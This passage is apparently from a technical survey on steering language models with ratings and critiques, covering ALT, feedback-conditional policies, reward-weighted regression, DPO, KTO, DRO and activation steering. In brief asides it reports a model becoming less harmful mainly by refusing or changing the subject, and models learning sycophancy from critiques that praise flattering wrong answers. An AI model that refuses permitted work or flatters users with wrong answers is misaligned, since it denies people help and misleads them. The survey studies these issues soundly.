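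Even when a combination of scores is common, the responses may not match it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original SteerLM includes no check that a response has the requested attributes. Its successor, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses to each request and uses a reward model to work out how probable each should be under the requested scores. It then trains the policy to match those probabilities more closely, using a KL loss. This enforces the request more directly but relies more on the learned reward model.

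A developer also has to choose the attributes before training, and must restart training to steer along another axis later. Castillo and colleagues call this the pre-committing problem. Their 844 features are meant to be enough to describe almost any target in combination. Training also shows the model only some of the features each time, marked as present or absent. A user can therefore specify a few features without inventing values for the others, which avoids many impossible requests.

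Choosing the right few of the 844 features is difficult, so the team built a tool that accepts a one-sentence description. Matching that sentence to the features' descriptions worked badly. The resulting settings had a similarity of only 0.03 to those that examples of the target text would have given, so a feature's description is evidently a poor guide to its effect on the text. A learned correction raised the similarity to 0.41.

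### Ratings in plain words

Written feedback does not need a fixed list of attributes. A comment such as "correct but too long" contains two judgements, and the next comment can cover something nobody had planned to score. A pretrained model has also already learned roughly what the words mean, whereas a new token or a position on a numerical scale starts with little or no meaning.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) tested the second advantage almost in isolation. Its method, ALT, follows Quark's loop of writing, scoring and retraining, but expresses each rating as a phrase. In the toxicity experiment, five phrases from "Lowest Toxicity" to "Maximum Toxicity" replaced Quark's five new tokens and carried exactly as much information about the response.

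The phrases still helped. With the same GPT-2 model and prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts was 0.4% for ALT and 1.8% for Quark. The average score of the worst of the 25 texts was 0.082 for ALT and 0.148 for Quark. The paper's headline claim, a 62% reduction in this score compared with PPO, is less reliable because Google changed the Perspective scorer after the PPO results appeared. Rescoring Quark's texts with the newer version lowered their average worst score from 0.196 to 0.148. Compared with the rescored Quark, ALT's reduction is 45%.

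For summaries of Reddit posts, the team used a six-billion-parameter model and a trained reward model, whose scores they converted into five words from "Excellent" to "Horrible". GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to those of a PPO-trained model in 50% of cases, and preferred summaries from the team's version of Quark to PPO's in 36%. ALT's summaries were about a third shorter than PPO's. ALT trained on 19,000 prompts, compared with 116,000 for PPO, but this didn't reduce the amount of generated text because the team sampled 96 summaries per prompt.

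In the dialogue experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each response into one of four categories, from "Harmless and very helpful" to "Harmful", and there was no separate reward model. After 20 rounds, the number of responses in the top category had risen by 49% and the number of harmful ones had fallen by 50%. The team also trained a model in the style of SteerLM on the same judgements, written as numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". That model became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing or changing the subject. It differed from the original SteerLM in several ways, so the result is better evidence about the effect of writing judgements as words rather than numbers than about SteerLM itself.

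In all three successes, the feedback came from a short fixed list. When GPT-3.5 Turbo instead wrote free comments on the summaries, training failed. After six rounds, GPT-4 preferred the new summaries to the starting model's 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the reward model scored the new ones slightly lower. Abadal Lloret and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary but was more consistent with a fixed list. They suspect that this inconsistency caused the failure.

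### The feedback-conditional policy

Free-form comments worked better a year later. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained what they call a feedback-conditional policy on mathematics and general reasoning questions. Its target is again the Bayes distribution, this time conditioned on a written critique. Reinforcement learning could aim for the same target, but it would require the probability that a reviewer would write exactly that critique, which nobody can compute for a human reviewer. Supervised training needs only examples of critiques that reviewers wrote.

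In the offline stage, the seven-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5, wrote eight answers to each question. The team dropped questions where all eight answers were right or all were wrong, and picked one right and one wrong answer for each remaining question. GPT-5-nano wrote a critique of each answer. Qwen2.5 then learned to produce the answer given the critique and the question, with the critique placed first between two special markers.

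In the online stage, the software drew a favourable critique from a pool collected earlier and put it before a new question. The model answered, GPT-5-nano wrote a new critique of the answer, and the model then trained on the answer with the new critique in place of the original one. If the prompt asked for a "correct and clear" answer but the model gave a muddled one, it trained on that answer labelled as muddled.

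The baselines used numerical feedback. Rejection sampling here meant training only on the correct answers. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers per question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its scores came from the same GPT-5-nano reviews. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

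| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional, offline only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO from the base model | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, offline and online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Offline, the written critiques did slightly worse than a simple filter for correctness. With the online stage, the method matched GRPO. Its 0.3-point lead is too small to count as a win, and it depends on a training setting. The method reached 38.7% with four updates per batch of new answers, but 35.3% with the default of smaller batches and one update. For a developer with only a fixed set of rated samples, the offline result is the relevant one, and it gives no reason to prefer critiques to marks on questions with checkable answers.

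The critiques did give more control. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the offline model scored 68.5% after a favourable critique and 17.1% after a scathing one, compared with 63.8% for the base model. Learning from bad answers therefore made the model do very badly after a scathing critique without spoiling its performance after a favourable one. A critique that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%.

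Some requests became unstable in the online stage. When the favourable critiques praised concise answers, the model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer praised them as concise, and further training shortened them again. The team removed critiques about length from the pool, and answers then grew steadily longer. A human reader would take "concise" to mean short enough and no shorter, but nothing in this loop sets a lower limit on length.

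Luo and colleagues used some verification, conversion to scores and filtering in their experiments, although they say the method needs none of these. They gave GPT-5-nano the reference answer to judge correctness, discarded questions that were too easy or too hard, and used numerical scores to decide which critiques counted as favourable.

GPT-5-nano had to write its critiques in general terms, without mentioning where an answer went wrong. This restriction probably matters for conditioning, because "clear and correct" can precede any question, whereas "the sign in step three is wrong" describes one answer to one problem, and requesting its opposite in advance would not be useful. The restriction also makes the critiques more like ALT's fixed phrases, which may be part of why they succeeded where GPT-3.5 Turbo's comments failed. The newer reviewer and the use of a task with reference answers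 could equally explain the difference.

Luo and colleagues hope that written feedback will let a model combine qualities that never appeared together in its samples. An image generator that has seen bananas and surfers can draw a surfing banana, so a language model that has seen "correct but long" and "short but wrong" might produce something correct and short. The benchmark runs don't test this, because the favourable critiques were taken from those that real answers had received.

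### When the critique is wrong

A model that learns from critiques may learn to follow all of them, including false ones. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about ALT and the feedback-conditional policy, and connect it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with mistaken users.

The objection fits some methods better than others. In one common design, the model is given a draft and a critique and learns to write the revision. If every critique in the training data leads to a change, the model has no examples of rejecting one. In ALT and the feedback-conditional policy, the critique instead describes a response the model has already written, and the model learns which responses draw which critiques, so a false critique is a wrong label. A few random false critiques make the conditions harder to distinguish. A reviewer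 who regularly praises flattering wrong answers teaches the model to write them on request, as the raters did in the toy case.

Luo and colleagues reply that critiques need only be honest, not detailed or expert. To support this, they replaced the reviewer's critiques with comments in the style of an ordinary user, such as "I'm satisfied with the final result." Accuracy in mathematics fell by 2.5 points, to 32.8%, but stayed well above the base model's 27.0%. This shows that vague feedback is usable. It provides little evidence about false feedback, because GPT-5-nano wrote both the critiques and the comments in one reply and could see the reference answer, so it would rarely have praised a wrong answer by mistake.

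Tayal and colleagues look for the remedy outside the policy, in models trained specifically to give critiques and in records of where each piece of feedback came from. The critique models are again learned scorers, but they output sentences.

### Steering without training

The easiest way to use ratings is to put them in the prompt of a model that was never trained on them. Simply asking for a certain rating seems to do very little. As a control, Luo and colleagues gave an ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 the same critiques, with a sentence telling it to expect them. It scored between 76% and 78% on MATH500 whether the critique was very positive or very negative. They attribute this to the model having been trained only on good answers.

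Rated examples give the model more information. The prompt contains earlier responses with their scores and an instruction to write one that would score higher. Language models can often learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is known as in-context learning. Here, the model has to infer what makes a response score well. The number of examples that fit in the prompt limits how much it can infer, and the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

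*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced optimisation by prompting, or OPRO, which uses rated examples in the prompt to search for better ones, mainly instructions for solving test questions. The prompt lists earlier instructions from lowest to highest accuracy, and the model proposes new ones. A program measures the accuracy of each proposal and adds the best to the list. Every new proposal must be scored, but this doesn't require a learned scorer when the questions have known answers.

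Agents that keep a memory do something similar with written text. Tayal and colleagues describe Reflexion, which stores written feedback from earlier attempts, and ExpeL, which extracts lessons by comparing successes with failures. They warn that a wrong lesson in memory can make an agent repeat the same mistake.

Improvement in a loop like this doesn't prove that the model uses the ratings. The model might just copy the style of the examples, and its outputs would still improve because the program selects the best ones as examples. To find out whether the ratings matter, an experimenter has to keep the same examples and change or remove their ratings.

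Early classification tests of this kind suggested that models were copying the examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that random labels in the examples barely reduced accuracy. The examples apparently helped by showing the format and the possible answers. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that when every label in the prompt was reversed, small models mostly ignored the reversal, while the largest ones followed it. Labels aren't quite ratings, but the OPRO experiments tested the effect of scores directly. The same lists of instructions led to worse proposals without the scores, so the scores did give the model information beyond the order and content of the list.

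In-context reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the model has to learn from its own attempts and their rewards, including failures. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues tested this on classification tasks in *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (2024). When the prompt held all earlier attempts with their rewards, the models tended to keep giving the same answer. They learned much better when the software put only a random selection of successful attempts in the prompt. The models were evidently poor at inferring from a low reward what to do instead, though newer models may be better at this. With only successes in the prompt, every example has the same rating, so the model can't learn anything from the ratings, which the software has already used to choose the examples.

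## Using ratings without showing them to the model

Ratings can also determine what a model learns without appearing in the text it reads, so the finished model doesn't take a "good" token or target score as input. The methods differ mainly in how they treat low-rated samples. Some drop them, some imitate them with less weight, and some make the model less likely to produce them. Activation steering doesn't change the model's weights and instead uses the samples to compute a correction to its internal activations.

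### Filtering and its relation to conditional training

In filtering, the developer picks a threshold t, discards every sample with a rating below it, and trains on the rest with ordinary next-token prediction. Training maximises

Σ log π(y|x), summed over the samples with r(x,y) > t

Filtering the toy dataset leaves the 540 samples with good ratings, and an ideal model trained on them would write exactly what conditional training produces after the good token. This is because the conditional training objective has one part for good samples after the good token and another for bad samples after the bad token, and the first part is the filtering objective. The two methods therefore have the same target whenever they use the same data, threshold and unit of text.

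Conditional training also uses the other 460 samples, which filtering discards. The same weights produce the text after both the good and bad tokens, so what the model learns from bad samples can improve what it writes after the good token. This should matter most when good samples are scarce. If only one of 100 responses to a hard prompt is good, filtering keeps only that one, while conditional training keeps all 100.

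The 2023 pretraining experiments by Korbak and colleagues don't isolate this difference, because they applied tags to single sentences or lines but filtered whole documents. A document with one insult in 50 sentences could pass the filter, so the two methods didn't target quite the same text.

### Weighting samples by their rating

Reward-weighted regression keeps every sample and multiplies its contribution to training by a factor that grows with its rating. Training maximises

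Σ exp(r(x,y)/β)·log π(y|x), summed over all samples

If the samples come from the reference model, response y makes up a share π0(y|x) of the data for prompt x. Weighting each sample by exp(r(x,y)/β) makes that share proportional to π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), which is the KL-regularised optimum π*. Supervised training on the weighted data can therefore aim at the same policy as RLHF, provided the dataset contains enough of the responses that π* favours.

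The toy dataset can illustrate one weighting step, with r = 1 for a good mark, r = 0 for a bad mark, and β = 1. Each good sample then has weight e, about 2.72, and each bad sample has weight 1. Response A has 250 of each, so its total weight is 250 × 2.72 + 250 = 930. The totals for B, C and D are 509, 255 and 234. Dividing each total by their sum, 1,928, gives 48% for A, 26% for B, 13% for C and 12% for D.

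A smaller β widens the gap between good and bad samples. At β = 0.2, a good sample counts 148 times as much as a bad one and, to the nearest percent, the result is the same as filtering. Lowering β further changes almost nothing, because all good marks have the same weight. The KL optimum for β = 0.2 was much more selective, with only 18% A and 54% B, because it used each response's average rating as r. To reach that distribution by weighting, a developer would have to collect several marks per response and average them before taking the exponential.

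Reward-weighted regression still trains the model to imitate low-rated samples. At β = 1, a bad sample has 37% of the weight of a good one. This may help explain why the method improved behaviour so little in the 2023 experiments.

Advantage-weighted regression weights each response by exp((r − V)/β), where V is an estimate of the expected reward. If V depends only on the prompt, it scales the weights of all responses to that prompt equally, so the target for each prompt stays the same, but easy prompts, where most responses score well, no longer dominate training. Korbak's team tested a version that estimates V at every token, using an extra output on the language model. Both regression methods produced slightly more repetitive text than ordinary pretraining.

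A weight can also depend on the model being trained. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, start from a connection between filtering and reinforcement learning. Let R be 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The policy's average reward equals the average of R·π(y|x)/π0(y|x) over samples from the reference model. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u,

E[R] ≥ constant + P(good)·(average of log π(y|x) over good samples)

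Training on good samples therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. The bound is exact when the policy equals the reference model and gets looser as the policy diverges from it.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), an earlier method that Zhu's team analysed, tightens this bound by weighting each good sample by its probability under the current model. In the toy case, one such step on the 540 good samples would give 72% A, 21% B, 5% C and 2% D. Further steps would concentrate the model on A, the most common of the responses that raters sometimes accept. Zhu and colleagues describe the same feedback loop in real training, where the model learns from fewer and fewer of its samples and drifts from where it started. Their method, ASFT, adds a KL penalty to limit the drift.

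They compared the methods on medical questions with Llama 2 7B and on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Medical, 10,000 samples | Mathematics, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 30.5 |

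The KL penalty alone brought no benefit, so ASFT's advantage comes from combining it with the weights. However, DFT did slightly better than ASFT on mathematics with 30,000 samples. All the training samples were demonstrations to imitate, so the experiments show only that the weighting of good samples matters, not how best to use bad ones.

### Pushing low-rated samples down

Unlikelihood training gives low-rated samples an active role. It raises the probability of good samples as usual, and for each token in a bad sample it raises the total probability of all other tokens:

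Σ log π(y|x) over good samples + α·Σ log(1 − π(token | preceding text)) over the tokens of bad samples

The coefficient α sets the strength of the push. If every response in the toy case were a single token and α were 1, an ideal model would reach the distribution in the last column:

| Response | Reference | Weighted, β = 1 | Filtered | Unlikelihood, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 50% | 48% | 46% | 33% |
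| B: correct, explained | 20% | 26% | 33% | 42% |
| C: flattering, wrong | 10% | 13% | 17% | 22% |
| D: refusal | 20% | 12% | 4% | 3% |

Unlikelihood training lowers A's probability more than filtering does because the 250 bad marks for A now count against it. Most of the probability taken from A goes to B and C, which the raters couldn't tell apart. As a result, only 75% of answers are correct, compared with 80% after filtering.

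Real responses contain many tokens, and most tokens in a bad response are harmless. But the objective makes all of them less likely in their contexts, which probably contributes to the method's uneven results. On toxicity, Korbak's team found that unlikelihood training produced the model most resistant to hostile prompts by a wide margin, but that model was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, a standard test of comprehension. On personal information, the method preserved that ability but produced the least resistant model.

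### Deriving Direct Preference Optimization

Weighting by exp(r/β) requires a numerical reward for each sample, which comparisons don't supply. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train the policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The standard pipeline starts with a reward and looks for the best policy under it. DPO rearranges the formula for that optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy.

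The starting point is π*(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms gives

log π*(y|x) = log π0(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

and solving for r gives

r(x,y) = β·log[π*(y|x) / π0(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

This equation alone doesn't help, because nobody can compute Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β·log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

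r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) = β·log[π*(y1|x) / π0(y1|x)] − β·log[π*(y2|x) / π0(y2|x)]

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy π that it is training. For a pair in which the rater preferred yw to yl, the loss is

L = −log σ( β·log[π(yw|x) / π0(yw|x)] − β·log[π(yl|x) / π0(yl|x)] )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. This is the loss that the standard pipeline uses to train a reward model, with a log ratio of probabilities in place of the reward model's output. Training needs the pairs, the policy and a frozen copy of the reference model, but no newly generated text. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO is much simpler to implement than RLHF and more stable to train.

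Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, weighted by how badly the policy currently ranks the pair. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight approaches 1 if the policy strongly favours the rejected response and 0 if it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. Even with the weighting, the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can decrease while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls by a larger factor.

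The derivation also assumes that π0 is the model that generated the responses. When the pairs come from another source, as they usually do in public datasets, Rafailov's team first fine-tunes a model on the preferred responses and uses it as π0. They report that, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

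### The implicit reward

The log ratio in the DPO loss is the implicit reward:

r̂(x,y) = β·log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. In the toy case, the optimum for β = 0.2 has implicit rewards of −0.20 for A, 0.20 for B and C, and −0.60 for D. The original rewards were 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B and C, and 0.1 for D. Each implicit reward is lower than the original by β·log Z(x), which is 0.70 here, so the differences between the responses' rewards are unchanged. Someone with access to both the trained model and the reference model could calculate from their probabilities how much better the raters thought B was than D.

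In this sense, the policy is also a reward model. It can score any response to any prompt, including responses that nobody rated. Scoring only requires comparing the log probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the response.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the log ratio doesn't restrict which preferences the model can learn. Reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences, and under mild assumptions, every family of such functions includes the implicit reward of some policy.

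Because the constant is missing, an implicit reward of 0.20 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. A developer can't use it to decide whether the model handles medical questions better than legal ones. Optimising the same policy against the score again at the same β wouldn't help either, because the policy is already the KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward. A developer can still use the score to rank new samples or another model's responses. How well it ranks unrated responses depends on how the network generalises, as with any reward model.

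### Single ratings need a baseline

Chat users give one response a thumbs up or thumbs down far more often than they compare two. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue that these ratings are cheaper and more natural to collect, and that comparisons get harder as both responses improve. But with only one response, there is no second equation to subtract, so the term β·log Z(x) does not cancel.

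This term is the baseline that determines whether a rating counts as high or low for a given prompt. In the toy case at β = 0.2, the baseline is 0.70. Response A's reward of 0.5 is below it, so A's probability falls from 50% to 18%. On a harder prompt with a baseline of 0.3, a response with the same reward should become more likely. A method that ignored the baseline could raise A's probability instead of lowering it.

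Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method that Richemond's team proposes, learns the baseline. A second network reads the prompt and outputs a number V(x), and both networks train to minimise

½·( r(x,y) − V(x) − β·log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)] )²

The expression in brackets is the equation for r with V(x) in place of β·log Z(x), so it is zero when both networks are right. Training makes a response more likely if its rating exceeds V(x) and less likely if it falls short. The squared log ratio keeps the policy from moving too far from the reference model. Richemond and colleagues prove that the KL optimum and its true baseline are the only solution if the dataset can contain every response the reference model can produce.

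In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline from the reward only reduces noise. Here, the samples come from a fixed dataset rather than from the policy, so leaving out the baseline V(x) would change the solution.

DRO's squared error also handles noisy marks differently from reward-weighted regression. The average minimizes squared error, so with enough good and bad marks, DRO in effect uses each response's average rating. On the toy data at β = 0.2, DRO would reach the KL optimum of 18% A, while reward-weighted regression on the same marks gives 46%.

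The proof assumes many responses to each prompt, but a log of user feedback may contain only one. A large enough value network could then memorise every rating and set V(x) equal to it, which would make the loss zero without any change to the policy. DRO can learn from such data only if the value network is forced to generalise across similar prompts. The experiments don't test this directly because they use UltraFeedback, which has several rated responses to each prompt.

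Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) avoids a second network by using a cruder baseline. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived it from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less to them. With ρ for the log ratio log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)], the loss is

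- λD·(1 − σ(β(ρ − z0))) for a response with a good rating
- λU·(1 − σ(β(z0 − ρ))) for a response with a bad rating

The reference point z0 is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log ratio of the policy's own outputs. Measuring it exactly would require generating text, so KTO estimates it. KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt, averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. It uses the same estimate for every sample in the batch.

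If training makes all sorts of text more likely along with the good responses, the reference point z0 rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good responses. But z0 can't account for some prompts being harder than others. Richemond and colleagues object that KTO in effect assumes the same Z for every prompt in a batch, which biases the resulting policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that their estimate is biased, but reply that human reference points are biased too.

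In the toy case, the policy equals the reference model at the first KTO update, so all log ratios and z0 are zero. With λD = λU = 1, each good sample pulls its response up as strongly as each bad sample pulls it down. The net pull is 160 samples upwards for B, 80 upwards for C, 160 downwards for D and zero for A. KTO thus follows the majority of marks for each response. Later, the pull weakens for samples whose log ratio has moved far from z0 in either direction. This limits the influence of samples that are very hard to fit, some of which may have false labels.

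The weights λD and λU compensate for uneven numbers of good and bad samples. Ethayarajh's team recommends giving the good samples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good sample for every ten bad ones, λD should be 10 to 15 times λU. For tasks like preventing toxicity, where avoiding bad outputs matters most, they suggest giving the bad samples more total weight. *MR-Align* (2025), which presents a method for making reasoning models more factual, uses KTO on unpaired samples and describes it as robust to such imbalance.

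### Comparing the losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared conditional training with methods that use the ratings only in the loss. They trained seven Pythia and Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on three public preference datasets. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with the preferred responses in the test data. DPO did at least as well as conditional training at every size, but the differences were statistically significant only at about 13 billion parameters and above. For models with up to seven billion parameters, none of the methods added much to ordinary fine-tuning on preferred responses.

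Most surprisingly, a version of PPO trained on the fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one, matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama. It used neither a learned reward nor newly generated text, though it was still sensitive to its training settings. The team concludes that the form of the loss can matter as much as the quality of the reward signal.

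KTO was designed for single ratings, but its main experiments split each preference pair into a good and a bad sample so that KTO can use the same data as DPO. The table shows results in percent for a Zephyr-family model that had already had ordinary fine-tuning and was then trained for one pass over UltraFeedback. GSM8K tests school mathematics, BIG-Bench Hard tests difficult reasoning, and HumanEval tests coding.

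| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 30.7 |
| KTO without z0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 30.7 |

KTO clearly beat DPO on mathematics and reasoning, even when trained on only one response from each pair, half the data. The reference point accounts for only a few points of the gain. The flattening of the loss matters far more. Replacing the logistic function with a straight line, so that each sample's influence never weakened, made the score on BIG-Bench Hard collapse to 6.1. Rafailov's unweighted version of DPO had a similar problem. A loss that lowers the probability of bad samples apparently needs some way to stop lowering it.

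Other results suggest that KTO doesn't need pairs. With Llama 7B, it still outperformed DPO when trained on all the bad samples but only 10% of the good ones. With Mistral 7B and one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, KTO's responses beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full data. The margins of error overlap, so this shows only that KTO kept up with DPO on much less data. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO also worked without prior fine-tuning, whereas DPO without that step produced long, rambling responses.

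Richemond's team compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 models with 770 million and three billion parameters and PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons at the smaller size and 57.5% at the larger. The team tried three regularisation strengths for KTO and kept the best, while DRO used a default value, so the tuning seems fair to KTO. The data favoured DRO, which learned from the full numerical scores. KTO accepts only good or bad labels, so the team labelled a response good if its score exceeded the batch average. DRO's lead therefore comes from both a better baseline and more detailed ratings.

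A separate test measured how much the baseline contributes. After a shortened training run, DRO beat the starting model in 76.6% of comparisons when V(x) varied by prompt and in 72.1% when a whole batch shared one value. It won only 55.5% when the policy and V(x) shared a network. The learned baseline therefore needs a second network, and Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it on few tasks and at small scale.

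The form of the ratings narrows the choice of loss more reliably than these comparisons, which don't establish a general ranking. DPO suits pairwise preferences, KTO suits good-or-bad marks, and DRO suits numerical scores, preferably with several responses to each prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who proposed KTO, argue that no single loss is best everywhere.

### Steering activations with the difference between good and bad

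Rated samples can also steer a model without changing its weights. For every token a language model reads, it holds a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer adds to. These numbers, the activations, represent what the model has computed about the text so far. If good and bad responses produce systematically different activations, adding the difference between them while the model writes may push it towards good responses.

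La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, turned this idea into a method called PALRS. It works as follows:

1. The model reads 100 preferred and 100 rejected responses from a preference dataset, without the questions they answer.
2. At each candidate layer and token position, the software averages the activations for each group and subtracts the rejected average from the preferred one. The candidate positions are the formatting tokens that follow the text, and the layers lie between 30% and 90% of the way through the network.
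3. The software picks the difference vector that aligns most strongly with the average activation for preferred responses, and rescales it to the same length as that average.
4. During use, the software adds the vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations of every token at the chosen layer.

Low-rated samples affect the vector only through their average. The calculation never compares two answers to the same question, so single good-or-bad ratings would in principle work as well as pairs, as long as both groups covered similar questions. α can be changed after the vector is computed, unlike β in the training losses, and setting it to zero restores the original model.

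La Cava and Tagarelli extracted one vector from a mathematics dataset and another from a coding dataset, and tested them on five instruction-tuned models using reduced versions of standard benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | With mathematics vector | HumanEval, unsteered | With code vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 34 | 41 | 38 | 48 |
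| Llama 3B | 62 | 70 | 60 | 67 |
| Llama 8B | 72 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 53 | 15 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75 | 77 | 52 | 60 |

Scores on five tests of general knowledge and reasoning changed little for most models, but Llama 3B's fell by a relative average of about 3% with the mathematics vector. The steering strength α has to be chosen carefully, because performance suffered in every model at α = 1, and in Mistral and Llama 1B starting at 0.4 to 0.6.

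These gains are probably too optimistic. The researchers searched over random seeds, token positions, layers and strengths, and reported the best configuration for each model and task. They don't describe using a separate set of problems to choose it. With so many configurations, some would do well on a small benchmark by chance.

The vectors may also capture something less specific than a preference for correct mathematics or code. In OLMo, the code vector raised the mathematics score to 78%, slightly higher than the mathematics vector did, but in Llama 3B each vector lowered the score on the other task. Comparing the vectors with ones from randomly relabelled responses could help show what they represent.

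PALRS also beat DPO on the same 100 pairs in every model. Its mathematics scores were on average 10% higher in relative terms, and it took about a tenth of the time, apparently not counting the search for the best configuration. However, DPO made fewer than 40 updates, at a low learning rate, because it trained for only three passes over the 100 pairs in batches of at least eight. On Llama 8B's coding test, PALRS had the same lead over DPO as over the unsteered model, so DPO apparently hadn't improved the model's score there. The comparison supports activation steering as a fast option when a developer has only about 100 pairs, but it doesn't show how the method would compare with DPO on the thousands of pairs that DPO normally uses.

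## What the dataset must contain: coverage, luck and long tasks

Rated samples can steer a model only towards behaviour that the dataset contains or that the network can infer from it. The most exact results on this limit come from reinforcement learning on logged data, where conditional training is applied to agents that act over many steps. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) proves when this approach finds a good policy and gives examples where it can't. The researchers tested their claims on simulated robots, but the mathematics also applies to text.

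### The return and the reweighting formula

At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state. A complete run of H steps is a trajectory, and its return g is the sum of its rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. If the only rating comes at the end, the return is that rating.

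As in the Decision Transformer, the model learns to predict each action from the state and the trajectory's return, and the developer later requests a target return f. If π0 is the policy that produced the data, an ideal model with unlimited data would follow

π(a|s,f) = π0(a|s)·P(g = f | s,a) / P(g = f | s)

where g now counts the rewards still to come from state s. This is the Bayes formula for the good token, applied one step at a time. The factor P(g = f | s,a) is the chance of reaching the target after action a if π0 also makes all the later choices. It therefore depends on π0's later mistakes and on luck, as well as on the merit of the action.

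### When the model reaches its target

Theorem 1 of the paper limits how far the average return can fall short of the target. It has three conditions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the trajectories under π0 achieve exactly the target return.
- **Near-determinism.** For every state and action, the reward or next state differs from its usual value with probability at most ε.
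- **A consistent target.** The target falls by each reward the agent receives, so f(s) = f(s′) + r, where s′ is the next state.

Writing J for the model's average return, the theorem then guarantees

average target − J ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

The proof is easiest to follow when ε is zero. The probability of a whole sequence of actions is the product of the formula over all H steps. In a deterministic world with a consistent target, the numerator at each step equals the denominator at the next, so they cancel. This leaves the sequence's probability under π0 divided by the share of trajectories that reach the target, or zero if the sequence misses the target. The model therefore always reaches the target.

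Randomness makes each cancellation slightly inexact. Over H steps the errors add up to at most Hε(1/α + 1), and a miss lowers the return by at most H, so the loss from misses is at most ε(1/α + 1)H². Another εH² accounts for runs in which the right actions fail because of an unlikely outcome in the environment.

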